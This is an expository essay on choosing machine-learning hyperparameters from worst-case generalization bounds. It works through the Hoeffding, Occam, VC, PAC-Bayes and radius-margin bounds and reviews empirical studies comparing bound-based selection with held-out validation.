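# How far to trust hyperparameter settings derived from worst-case bounds

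## What a worst-case bound says and how a setting is read off it

In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a setting that the practitioner chooses rather than one the algorithm learns from data. Examples are the size of a model, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters), the share of its actions that an agent spends on exploring, and the number of tests a system must pass before release. Practitioners usually choose a hyperparameter by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Another way is to use a worst-case bound from learning theory, which is an upper limit on error proved to hold in every case that meets stated assumptions, including the least favourable. The bound usually depends on the hyperparameter, so one can calculate which value makes the bound smallest and use that value without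 running trials.

Whether this is a good idea turns on how the limit relates to the error people will actually see.

### Training error and true error

The standard theory deals with classifiers, which assign a label to each input. A classifier's training error is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. We can compute the training error but not the true error, because we don't know the distribution the examples come from. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error, and most of the bounds below put an upper limit on this gap.

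Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, says that all of these bounds assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution regardless of the others, and that future examples come from that distribution too. His example of a violation is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only assumption in his framework that no one can verify. In weather prediction, for instance, it holds roughly for days that are far apart. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, class a shift between training and test conditions as a systematic error, which does not shrink as the original sample grows.

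"Worst case" here covers the worst data distribution, and often the worst way of choosing a classifier after looking at the data. It does not cover a distribution that changes between training and use.

### One classifier, then many

Suppose someone settles on a classifier and only then looks at n fresh examples. Each example is like the flip of a coin whose bias is the unknown true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed average can stray. With probability at least 1 − δ,

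true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the accepted probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The inequality assumes independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a classifier chosen without using these examples. With 10,000 held-out items and 95% confidence, ln 20 is about 3.0 and the margin is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012. If a classifier errs on 8% of the held-out items, its true error is therefore below about 9.2% with 95% confidence, regardless of its size or how it was trained. Even this kind of bound is slightly loose. For 38 errors in 100 examples and δ = 0.1, Langford gets a two-sided interval of 0.26 to 0.50 from a similar formula and 0.30 to 0.47 from an exact binomial calculation.

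The training examples do not qualify as fresh, since the algorithm chose the classifier with them in view. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably have a lucky shot and get the place. The remedy is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their separate probabilities. It assumes nothing, not even independence. Give each of M candidate classifiers an equal share δ/M of the permitted failure probability, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these hold at once:

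true error ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the finite-class bound, the simplest case of uniform convergence, which is the property that training error and true error are close for every classifier in a class at once. Besides the i.i.d. assumption, it requires that the list of M candidates not depend on the data. The margin depends on M only through its logarithm. As Seldin points out, choosing a setting on held-out data is itself a choice from a finite class, so the same formula applies. With the 10,000 held-out items, the margin is 0.012 for a single setting, 0.019 for 100 settings and 0.029 for a million.

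The shares need not be equal. One can give more of δ to classifiers that one expects to do well, provided the weights add up to at most 1 and one fixes them before seeing the data. A convenient way to do this is to write each classifier in a code where no description is the beginning of another, and to give a classifier with a b-bit description the weight 2 to the power −b. That yields the description-length form, also known as the Occam's razor bound:

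true error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

A badly chosen code makes the bound looser. It does not make it false.

Now take a network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and 50,000 training examples. Its description is 32 million bits long, and at 95% confidence the margin is about 15. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error rate. If someone can compress the trained network to 8,000 bits, using a code chosen beforehand, the margin drops to about 0.24. That margin applies to the compressed network and its own training error. It is informative but still much larger than the 0.012 from the held-out test. Getting a margin that small from the training data would require a description of about 16 bits.

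The number also depends on which theorem one uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a sharper version, without the square root, for classifiers that make no training errors. The argument is one-sided because it only has to rule out bad classifiers that got every training example right by luck. A classifier with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). If the 8,000-bit network fits its training data perfectly, the bound on its true error is 0.11.

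Better proofs cannot, in general, remove most of the looseness. Langford constructs learning problems on which the Occam bound is nearly exact, for any choice of weights, sample size and number of errors. In these problems the classifiers err independently of each other, so each has a separate chance of getting lucky. Real classifiers in one class tend to resemble each other. If they were all the same, the correct margin would be that for a single classifier, and the logarithm of M would be unnecessary. Much of the looseness in practice therefore depends on how far the problem at hand is from the worst case.

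### Classes too large to count

Networks with real-valued weights form infinite classes, so counting classifiers fails. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory counts the labellings that a class can produce on a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible assignment of two labels to them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points in general position and never four, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of VC dimension k, Zhao gives the bound in a common form, with C a universal constant:

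true error ≤ training error + √( C (k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The bound assumes i.i.d. data and a finite k that is small relative to n, but nothing about the distribution or the training algorithm. That generality makes it loose. With the explicit constants in Seldin's version, the margin is about 0.36 for a linear classifier on 100 inputs with 50,000 examples, and at least 3.3 for a class that can shatter twice as many points as there are examples.

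VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points. For networks whose units output only a sign, though, the dimension is at most of order p log p, where p is the number of parameters. The bound is then useful only when there are at least about as many training examples as parameters, and many deep networks have far more parameters than training examples. Zhao attributes this problem to counting every pattern the architecture could produce, including patterns that are unlikely on natural data or that training would never reach.

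The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measures something closer to what training did. It concerns a distribution Q over classifiers, from which one draws a new classifier for each prediction. Before seeing the data one picks a reference distribution P. After seeing the data one may pick any Q, and pays for its KL divergence from P, a measure in nats of how far apart two distributions are. Langford's version, loosened slightly to match the formulas above, holds for every Q simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ:

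average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n+1)/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound assumes i.i.d. data and a P that does not depend on the sample. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of 1/P for that classifier, and the bound reduces to the description-length bound apart from the small ln(n+1) term. The 8,000-bit network therefore gets 0.24 again. Spreading Q over many parameter settings that perform about equally well can tighten the bound, because a broad Q can be much closer to P than a single point is. The result covers only the randomised classifier, so applying it to a single deployed network requires a further argument.

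### The recipe

Langford observes that every bound of this kind implies a learning algorithm, which is to choose the classifier with the smallest bound. We can choose a hyperparameter setting k the same way, by writing the bound as a function B(k) and minimizing it over k.

One example is the depth of a decision tree that asks yes/no questions. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, each labelled 0 or 1, so if the questions at each depth are fixed in advance, there are 2^(2^d) trees of that depth. Seldin gives depth d a share 1/2^(d+1) of the failure probability and divides it equally among those trees. Each tree's share then determines the margin. The table applies his formula to 10,000 training examples at 95% confidence, with invented training errors.

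| Depth | Training error | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.201 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.378 | 0.388 |

Depth 6 minimizes the bound. Beyond that depth, the margin grows faster than the training error falls.

Sometimes calculus replaces the table. In the *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014), Hoeffding's inequality itself comes out of this procedure. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any positive number η that one picks beforehand,

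true error ≤ observed error + η/8 + ln(1/δ) / (ηn).

The second term rises with η and the third falls. They balance at η = √( 8 ln(1/δ) / n ), and substituting this value gives the margin √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) from above. This η appears only in a proof, but bounds for quantities that people have to set often have the same shape, with one term that grows with the setting and one that shrinks. Theorists read settings off these bounds in the same way, and have had real success with learning rates.

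A bound used this way may provide four separate things: a guarantee, which is the number B(k) at the setting one ends up using; a ranking of the candidate settings from better to worse; a value, which is the setting that minimizes the bound; and a scaling rule, which describes how that minimizer moves when something else changes. In the example, η should shrink as 1/√n.

The recommended value, the scaling rule, the ranking of settings and the guarantee can fail separately. Suppose the constant in the η/8 term is four times too large, so that the true curve has η/32. The recommended η is then half of what it should be, but the sum of the two terms is only 25% above its minimum, and the 1/√n rule still holds. Adding any constant to the whole bound leaves the ranking unchanged, and B(k) has to be small only for the guarantee.

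Defenders of loose bounds rely on this difference. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reports that when published bounds are criticized as vacuous, the standard reply is that the constants are suboptimal, or that the purpose was to identify qualitative effects or inspire new algorithms. The paper answers that many bounds also get the dependencies wrong, and that VC-based explanations mispredict the effect of changing a network's width or depth. Langford was more hopeful about a PAC-Bayes bound he had applied to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by a wide margin. On eight datasets the bound was informative but looser than a held-out test, and he suggested that it might still have the right "shape" for choosing a setting. He cautioned that choosing by the bound improves the worst-case limit and "does not imply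 an improved true error".

### Why the size of the slack matters less than its evenness

Elementary algebra shows when the hope is justified. Write f(k) for the true error at setting k, and define the slack as slack(k) = B(k) − f(k), the amount by which the bound exceeds the truth. Let k* be the setting with the smallest true error and k′ the bound-optimal setting. The loss from using k′ in place of k* is

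f(k′) − f(k*) = [B(k′) − B(k*)] + [slack(k*) − slack(k′)].

The first bracket is zero or negative, because k′ minimises B. Therefore

f(k′) − f(k*) ≤ slack(k*) − slack(k′).

This does not depend on anything about learning, so it also holds if f is regret (the reward lost by not having made the best choice from the start) or some measure of harm.

If the slack is the same at every setting, the right-hand side is zero and the bound-optimal setting is truly the best one, even when the bound is absurdly large. If the slack is uneven, the recommendation can go wrong. Three model sizes are enough to see both:

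| Model | True error | Uneven slack | Bound with uneven slack | Bound with slack of 5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 5.12 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 5.09 |
| Large | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 5.06 |

Every bound in the fourth column is informative, but minimising the bound selects the small model, which has twice the error of the large one. Minimising the bound in the last column selects the best model, even though every bound there is vacuous. The last column is therefore better for choosing a setting, although the fourth is better for obtaining a guarantee.

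The inequality is a worst-case statement, so it can overstate the loss. In the uneven case it allows a loss of 0.35, but the actual loss is 0.06. The bound ranks two settings in the wrong order only when the difference in their slack exceeds the difference in their true errors. Slack can also vary between settings without moving the minimum, as it does when the bound is always ten times the true error. Because a valid bound never has negative slack, the loss cannot exceed slack(k*), the slack at the best setting, however loose the bound is elsewhere.

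For bounds of the form "training error plus margin", the slack is the margin minus the actual generalization gap. It is the same at every setting only if the margin and the gap grow by the same amount from one setting to the next. In the description-length bound, the margin grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits, regardless of the data. If the actual gap grows more slowly than that as models get larger, the slack increases with model size, and any resulting error will be toward choosing a model that is too small.

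## Choosing the size of a model

The decision-tree calculation is a small example of structural risk minimization, a method for choosing a model's complexity proposed by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of VC theory. The practitioner arranges the candidate classes in a nested sequence, where each class contains the one before it, as polynomials of degree 2 contain those of degree 1. Within each class, the learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest training error, which never rises as the classes grow. The practitioner then adds the VC margin for that class, which rises with its VC dimension d, and keeps the classifier with the smallest sum.

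The method comes with a guarantee. Write β(d) for the margin, e(d) for the lowest true error that any classifier in class d has, and suppose the margins hold for all classes at once. Then

true error of the chosen classifier ≤ the smallest value, over all d, of e(d) + 2β(d).

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) give a short proof in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. The chosen classifier has the smallest sum of training error and margin, so its true error is at most that sum for any other class. In class d, the lowest training error is at most e(d) + β(d), and adding the margin β(d) gives a bound of e(d) + 2β(d). The method therefore does nearly as well as someone who knew the right size in advance, as long as the margin at that size is small.

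### A contest between three rules

Kearns and colleagues tested the idea on a problem simple enough that they could measure everything exactly. The inputs are random points on the line from 0 to 1. The true label switches at the borders of 100 equal intervals, and noise flips each observed label with probability 0.2. Class d contains every function that switches label at most d times, and its VC dimension is d. An exact algorithm finds the function with the lowest training error in each class, so poor training can't distort the comparison.

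They compared three ways of choosing d from n examples. Vapnik's rule, in the form they used, minimizes

training error + (d/n) · (1 + √(1 + training error · n/d)).

The second rule, minimum description length, minimizes the number of bits needed to write down where the function switches and which training labels it gets wrong. The third rule trains on 90% of the examples and picks the d with the lowest error on the other 10%.

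Vapnik's original rule multiplies d by ln(2n/d) + 1 wherever d appears in the penalty. That factor protects against the worst of the functions that tie for lowest training error. Kearns and colleagues dropped it because it made the rule uncompetitive. With 2,000 examples and the correct 100 switches, the training error is about 0.20 and the original penalty is about 0.55, for a total of 0.75. A function that gives every input the same label has a training error of about 0.50 and no penalty, so the original rule would choose it over the true function. Without the logarithm, the penalty is 0.16 and the total for the true function falls to 0.36, so the rule chooses correctly. The rule that Kearns and colleagues tested therefore resembles the bound but no longer carries its guarantee.

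| Examples | Switches chosen by Vapnik's rule | Switches chosen by description length | Lowest true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 40 | about 200 | Description length |
| 2,000 | about 100 | about 650 | Vapnik's rule |
| 4,000 | about 100 | about 100 | All three similar |

At smaller sample sizes, description length chose functions that fitted every noisy label. With 500 examples this did less harm than choosing a function with 40 switches, which misses more than half of the real borders. With 2,000 it was a serious mistake, and at a noise rate of 0.4 the rule had still not recovered at 15,000 examples. Held-out selection was not the best of the three rules at any sample size, but it was always fairly close to the best, and it clearly beat each of the other two where that rule did badly.

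Kearns and colleagues tried halving the penalty in Vapnik's rule. The rule then found the real borders sooner, but it went on to fit noise and took longer than the description-length rule to return to 100 switches.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that no penalty works on every problem if the score depends only on the training error and d/n, and gets worse when either increases. In the first of two example problems, the true label never changes, so every switch the algorithm adds fits noise. The right d is 0, although the training error falls steadily as d grows. In the second, the label says whether the first n/2 bits of the input contain an odd number of ones, and class d can use only the first d bits. The training error barely moves until d reaches n/2, where the true error drops to zero. A penalty mild enough to select d = n/2 in the second problem will overfit in the first, while held-out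 selection succeeds in both. The two problems have to be tuned to the sample size, and Kearns and colleagues grant that the second is untypical. But the theorem does show why a fixed penalty can fail, which is that it relies on one relation between training error and true error when that relation varies across real problems.

Held-out selection also has a worst-case bound. Holding out a share γ of the examples gives an error no larger than any other selection rule would get from the remaining (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). The only condition is that the other rule never selects a complexity larger than some fixed power of n. Held-out selection can do badly when the model can't learn without the held-out examples. Otherwise, the bound is a good argument for setting aside some data for testing.

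The impossibility result also does not rule out penalties that use more of the data. In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi point out that any good estimate of error can be turned into a data-based penalty, so the two approaches are less opposed than the comparison suggests.

### The dispute over regression

Vapnik's approach did better in regression, where the model predicts a number. Squared error has no upper limit, so the theory needs an extra assumption about how often very large errors occur, and the resulting penalty multiplies the training error instead of adding to it. For a polynomial fitted to n points, with p = (degree + 1)/n, Cherkassky, Mulier and Vapnik (1996) used the factor

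1 / (1 − √(p − p ln p + ln n/(2n))).

Vapnik's theory has two constants, which equal 4 and 2 for the least favourable distributions. Cherkassky's group set both to 1. The penalty still multiplies the training error by 4.2 for a polynomial of degree 5 fitted to 30 points, compared with about 1.6 under generalized cross-validation, an older criterion. The group reported that their rule predicted more reliably than the classical ones.

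Wallace repeated the comparison in *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* (1997), with 1,000 simulated datasets per condition. Every method chose from the same set of polynomials, up to degree 20. He added minimum message length, a method he had helped to invent, which is related to description length. It penalizes a model for the length needed to state each coefficient to the precision the data support. The table shows some of his results for data with little noise.

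| Target function and number of points | Squared error | Message length | VC rule | Generalized cross-validation | Akaike's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sine, 10 | Mean | 0.19 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| Squared sine, 10 | Median | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Squared sine, 30 | Mean | 0.019 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Squared sine, 30 | Median | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 0.0053 | 0.0099 |
| Logarithm, 300 | Mean | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

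Cherkassky's main finding held up. When data were scarce, the VC rule easily beat the classical criteria, and its median error was close to that of message length. The rule derives from a worst-case analysis, yet in a few datasets it picked a polynomial that fitted the points and swung wildly between or beyond them. With 30 points, its worst error was 92, against a median of 0.0043. Wallace rejected the claim by Cherkassky's group that the best worst-case estimates generally give the best average ones. The VC rule beat message length when noise swamped the signal and a constant or a straight line was the best choice. With plenty of data, it could be too cautious. In one test with 900 noisy points, it chose degree 3 in 882 of the 1,000 datasets, and every other method had a lower median error.

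The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001) was harsher about structural risk minimization (SRM). In *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, Cherkassky and Ma (2003) objected that the textbook had misapplied the method, and published new comparisons. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, admitting "careless errors" in their original simulation. They had already replaced "SRM performs poorly overall" with "the performance of SRM is mixed". "Mixed" seems about right for the whole record on small models. In both lines of work, the penalties that did well had the form of a VC bound, but researchers had first removed or reduced the parts that make the bound valid in the worst case.

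### Networks with more parameters than examples

Practitioners got better neural networks when they ignored the natural advice from the VC bounds, which was to keep the number of parameters well below the number of training examples.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the conflict in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels and classified about 10% of the test images correctly, which is chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted every training example, but it classified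 about 86% of the test images correctly. Adding weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) and randomly altered copies of the images raised this to about 89%, so these standard precautions against overfitting were not the main reason the network generalized.

A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. It must be at least 0.9 to cover the gap with random labels, although the gap with true labels was 0.14. No improvement in the proof can bring it below 0.9. VC bounds for networks are of this type.

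The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that also depend on the trained network or the data, at least in principle, though some of these have other problems, including cases where uniform convergence itself fails. The description-length bound, for example, handles random labels correctly. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces all of them from the images typically needs a description at least that long. With 50,000 examples, the margin is then about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be when the network has learned nothing about new images. With true labels, a much shorter description may exist. The experiment discredits parameter count as a measure of what a network has learned, but leaves open whether a better measure would work.

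It also does not show that a larger model is always better. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

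Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the data are n examples with p independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and label noise of variance 1. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest coefficients. The noise then adds p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is well above it. For 100 examples, the added error is 1.0 with 50 inputs, 10 with 90 inputs and 11 with 110 inputs. It falls back to 1.0 with 200 inputs and to 0.11 with 1,000. Near p = n, only one solution fits, and it needs huge coefficients to match the noise. With many more inputs than examples, the algorithm can spread the noise thinly over all of them. Small coefficients also shrink the real signal, so in this example more inputs help overall only if they carry enough information. But the noise term alone is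 enough to make a penalty that rises steadily with p unreliable, because the penalty keeps rising past p = n while the error from noise falls again.

Large networks are much less sensitive to size than the VC bounds imply. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list as one of the central puzzles that performance depends only weakly on the number of parameters once a network is large enough. Their PAC-Bayes bound uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, it tracked the differences between datasets, training-set sizes and architectures very well. Although it is one of the better bounds available for deep networks, it can't capture the effect of a network's width, so it doesn't help in deciding how wide to make one.

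### Counting bits instead of parameters

A constructive reply to the random-label experiment is to measure how far the trained network can be compressed. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues more generally that decades-old PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds can account for double descent, harmless overfitting and the success of very large models. A model that can represent a vast number of functions can still generalize if it has a "soft inductive bias", Wilson's term for a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that is larger for higher-order coefficients. It can still fit noise, but it behaves like a low-degree polynomial when the data are simple. On this view, it is enough to penalize complicated functions, without limiting what the model can express.

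I find no gap in the mathematics of this position.

 The difficulty is practical, because the bound needs an actual compressed file, and nobody can compute the shortest one.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced such files for versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The smallest version has 124 million parameters, and the training collection had about 8 million documents. At 16 bits per parameter, the description-length margin is about nine times the whole range of the loss. Reducing it to a tenth of the range requires a file of about 230,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes. They got near this scale by training only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random procedure expands into changes to the full network. They also mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess, because the usual loss for language models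 otherwise has no upper limit. The bounds were informative, and larger models had better bounds and compressed further. However, models compressed this much write poor text.

A follow-up by much of the same group counted tokens (the word fragments that a model predicts) instead of documents, and obtained informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof treats them as a sequence and limits how surprising each token can be given the tokens before it. The resulting bound applies to newly drawn next tokens after the contexts in the training text, and does not directly cover new documents.

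Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used the same approach to study why larger language models generalize better. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored in fewer bits. They studied models trained with a fixed ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, describing the model takes 0.2 bits per training token at every size, so this part of the bound doesn't change as models grow. The other two parts shrink, so the bound on the generalization gap shrinks too. This bound therefore gets the effect of model size in the right direction, which VC theory did not. It explains why models trained at this ratio generalize better as they grow, but the ratio itself came from experiments.

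Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute that tight compression bounds explain much. They studied how the parts of an earlier bound of this family, published by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 for image classifiers, changed as the training set grew. The compressed network made many errors on its own training data, and these errors accounted for most of the bound's value. The training error rose towards the test error as the data grew, while the KL divergence, which is supposed to measure complexity, stayed almost flat. The KL divergence was also almost flat on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits much easier than CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound arguably measures how good the compression scheme is, and not why the original network generalizes.

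The guarantee still holds despite this criticism, since a bound may be valid and tight for uninteresting reasons. But the criticism weakens the case for using such a bound to choose settings. If most of the bound's value reflects damage done by compression, the model size with the smallest bound may be the one that compresses best. However, Zhang and Louis varied the data rather than the size of the network, and they tested image classifiers, so their result does not directly contradict the trend that Finzi and colleagues found in language models.

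### Fitting the curve instead

Developers of large language models choose the size by extrapolating from small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their loss with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget C leaves D = C/(6N). Substituting this and minimizing over N gives a best size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Their fitted exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, make that power about 0.45, and two other analyses of the runs gave about 0.5. They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and the smaller model did better.

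This is the same method as structural risk minimization, with a measured curve in place of a proved one. Measured curves can mislead too. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) put the power at 0.73, which makes models far too large for their data when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to learning-rate schedules that did not match the length of the runs, and better experiments corrected it. Meta later used small runs in the same way for Llama 3, arrived at 402 billion parameters, and built a model with 405 billion. Developers who expect heavy use often choose a smaller model than the formula gives and train it for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

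Learning theory contributed the form of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated their formula with the standard split into unavoidable error, error from a limited model and error from limited data. Theory also suggests exponents of about one half in simple settings, but the measured exponents were well below that. Bounds on the generalization gap were of little use. When a model trains on most of its text only once, each passage is new data, so the training loss is already close to the loss on fresh text from the same source. Choosing the model's size then means deciding how to spend the computing budget.

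## Choosing among trained models without held-out data

After training a model under each of many settings, one knows not only each model's size but also its weights and how far the training points lie from its decision boundary. Many bounds use this additional information. In principle, one can train on every labelled example, compute such a bound for each model, and keep the model with the smallest value.

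A generalization measure is a number used to compare trained models without held-out data. It should be larger for models with a larger generalization gap. Some measures are complete bounds, others leave out constants or whole terms, and a few have no proof. Incomplete and unproven measures can still be used here because only the order of the models matters.

### Support vector machines

The idea had an early success with support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM with the common Gaussian kernel has two main settings. C is the penalty for training points on the wrong side of the margin, and σ controls how far the influence of each training point reaches. Practitioners usually choose both by cross-validation. They split the data into k parts, train k times with a different part held out each time, and average the errors. In the extreme case, leave-one-out, each part is a single example. That takes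 as many training runs as there are examples, whereas the radius-margin bound needs only one:

number of leave-one-out errors ≤ 4R²‖w‖².

R is the radius of the smallest sphere containing the training points in the space where the SVM draws its boundary, and 1/‖w‖ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The bound assumes that the SVM separates the training data perfectly. The L2 SVM, which squares the penalties for misplaced points, is equivalent to a problem with perfect separation, but the L1 SVM, which doesn't square them, isn't.

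Duan, Keerthi and Poo (2003), in *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, compared the radius-margin bound, a VC bound and several other quick-to-compute measures with cross-validation. For the L2 version of the SVM, the radius-margin bound predicted the best settings very well. For the L1 version, none of these measures was as good as cross-validation on every dataset, though two did reasonably well.

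*Radius Margin Bounds for Support Vector Machines with the RBF Kernel* (Chung, Kao and colleagues, 2002) derived two tighter bounds for the L2 version and found that they chose worse settings than the original, so the original bound's success did not come from tightness. On one dataset, with σ fixed, the value of C chosen by the original bound gave 10.1% test error, compared with 12.5% for a tighter bound and 48% for the tightest. All three bounds overestimate the error badly when C is large, which pushes the minimum towards small values of C. The original bound also overestimates the error when C is small, which roughly balances this effect. The tighter bounds remove much of the excess at small C but leave the rest, so their overestimates are less even across values of C.

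The bound did less well on a larger problem with 49,990 training examples. It led to 2.17% test error for the L2 version, and a modified bound led to 2.91% for the L1 version. Cross-validation reached 1.41% but took much longer. Duarte and Wainer (2017), in *Empirical comparison of cross-validation and internal metrics for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, later compared cross-validation with five faster methods on 110 datasets, and cross-validation again chose the best settings overall. The distance between the two classes, a simple heuristic and the fastest method, came second, ahead of the radius-margin bound.

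### Ranking thousands of networks

Neural networks have more settings than SVMs, and researchers have proposed far more measures for them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 of these measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven hyperparameters: depth, width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size (the number of examples in each training step), dropout (the probability of switching off a unit at random during training) and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each. With five repetitions and a second dataset, this came to more than 10,000 networks.

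Every run was meant to stop at the same low training loss, because otherwise a measure could score well just by reflecting how far training had progressed. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so the network with the smallest generalization gap also had the smallest test error, or close to it.

The score was Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks is in the right order if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. τ is the share of all pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a fully reversed one. Without ties, a τ of 0.484 means that 74% of pairs are in the right order.

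For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a noisy oracle, which gives each network's true gap plus a random error. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10. The depth, learning-rate and dropout columns each compare networks that differ only in the named hyperparameter, and the next column averages such scores over all seven hyperparameters.

| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | Average of seven | All pairs |
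|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.909 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.251 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.546 | 0.705 | −0.076 | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| Oracle, error of 5 points | 0.384 | 0.305 | 0.375 | 0.256 | 0.438 |
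| Oracle, error of 2 points | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.487 | 0.714 |

VC dimension depends only on depth and width. Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this collection, so choosing the depth with the lowest VC dimension would nearly always have given the worst result. The spectral-norm bound multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Its correlation with the gap was negative for all seven hyperparameters, and using it to choose a network would usually have been worse than picking one at random.

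The PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures did much better. Both depend on how far one can disturb the weights before the training error reaches 10%. The PAC-Bayes bound uses random disturbances, while sharpness uses the most damaging direction. A bound built from sharpness is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound, yet it ranked the networks better, with a τ of 0.400 over all pairs. The looser bound was also the better guide for SVMs. The version of sharpness in the table, which scales the disturbance to the size of each weight and omits the other terms of the bound, did better still.

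A practitioner could have got much of this benefit from rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues also scored the conventional rule for each hyperparameter, such as that higher learning rates generalize better. The conventional rules beat sharpness on dropout, by 0.969 to 0.148, and also on depth and batch size. They were about equal on learning rate and weight decay. Sharpness was better for width and the choice of optimizer, where the conventional rules had little or no value.

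The score over all pairs can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked depth perfectly and everything else at random would score 0.362, higher than the PAC-Bayes bound, but would average only 0.11 over the seven hyperparameters.

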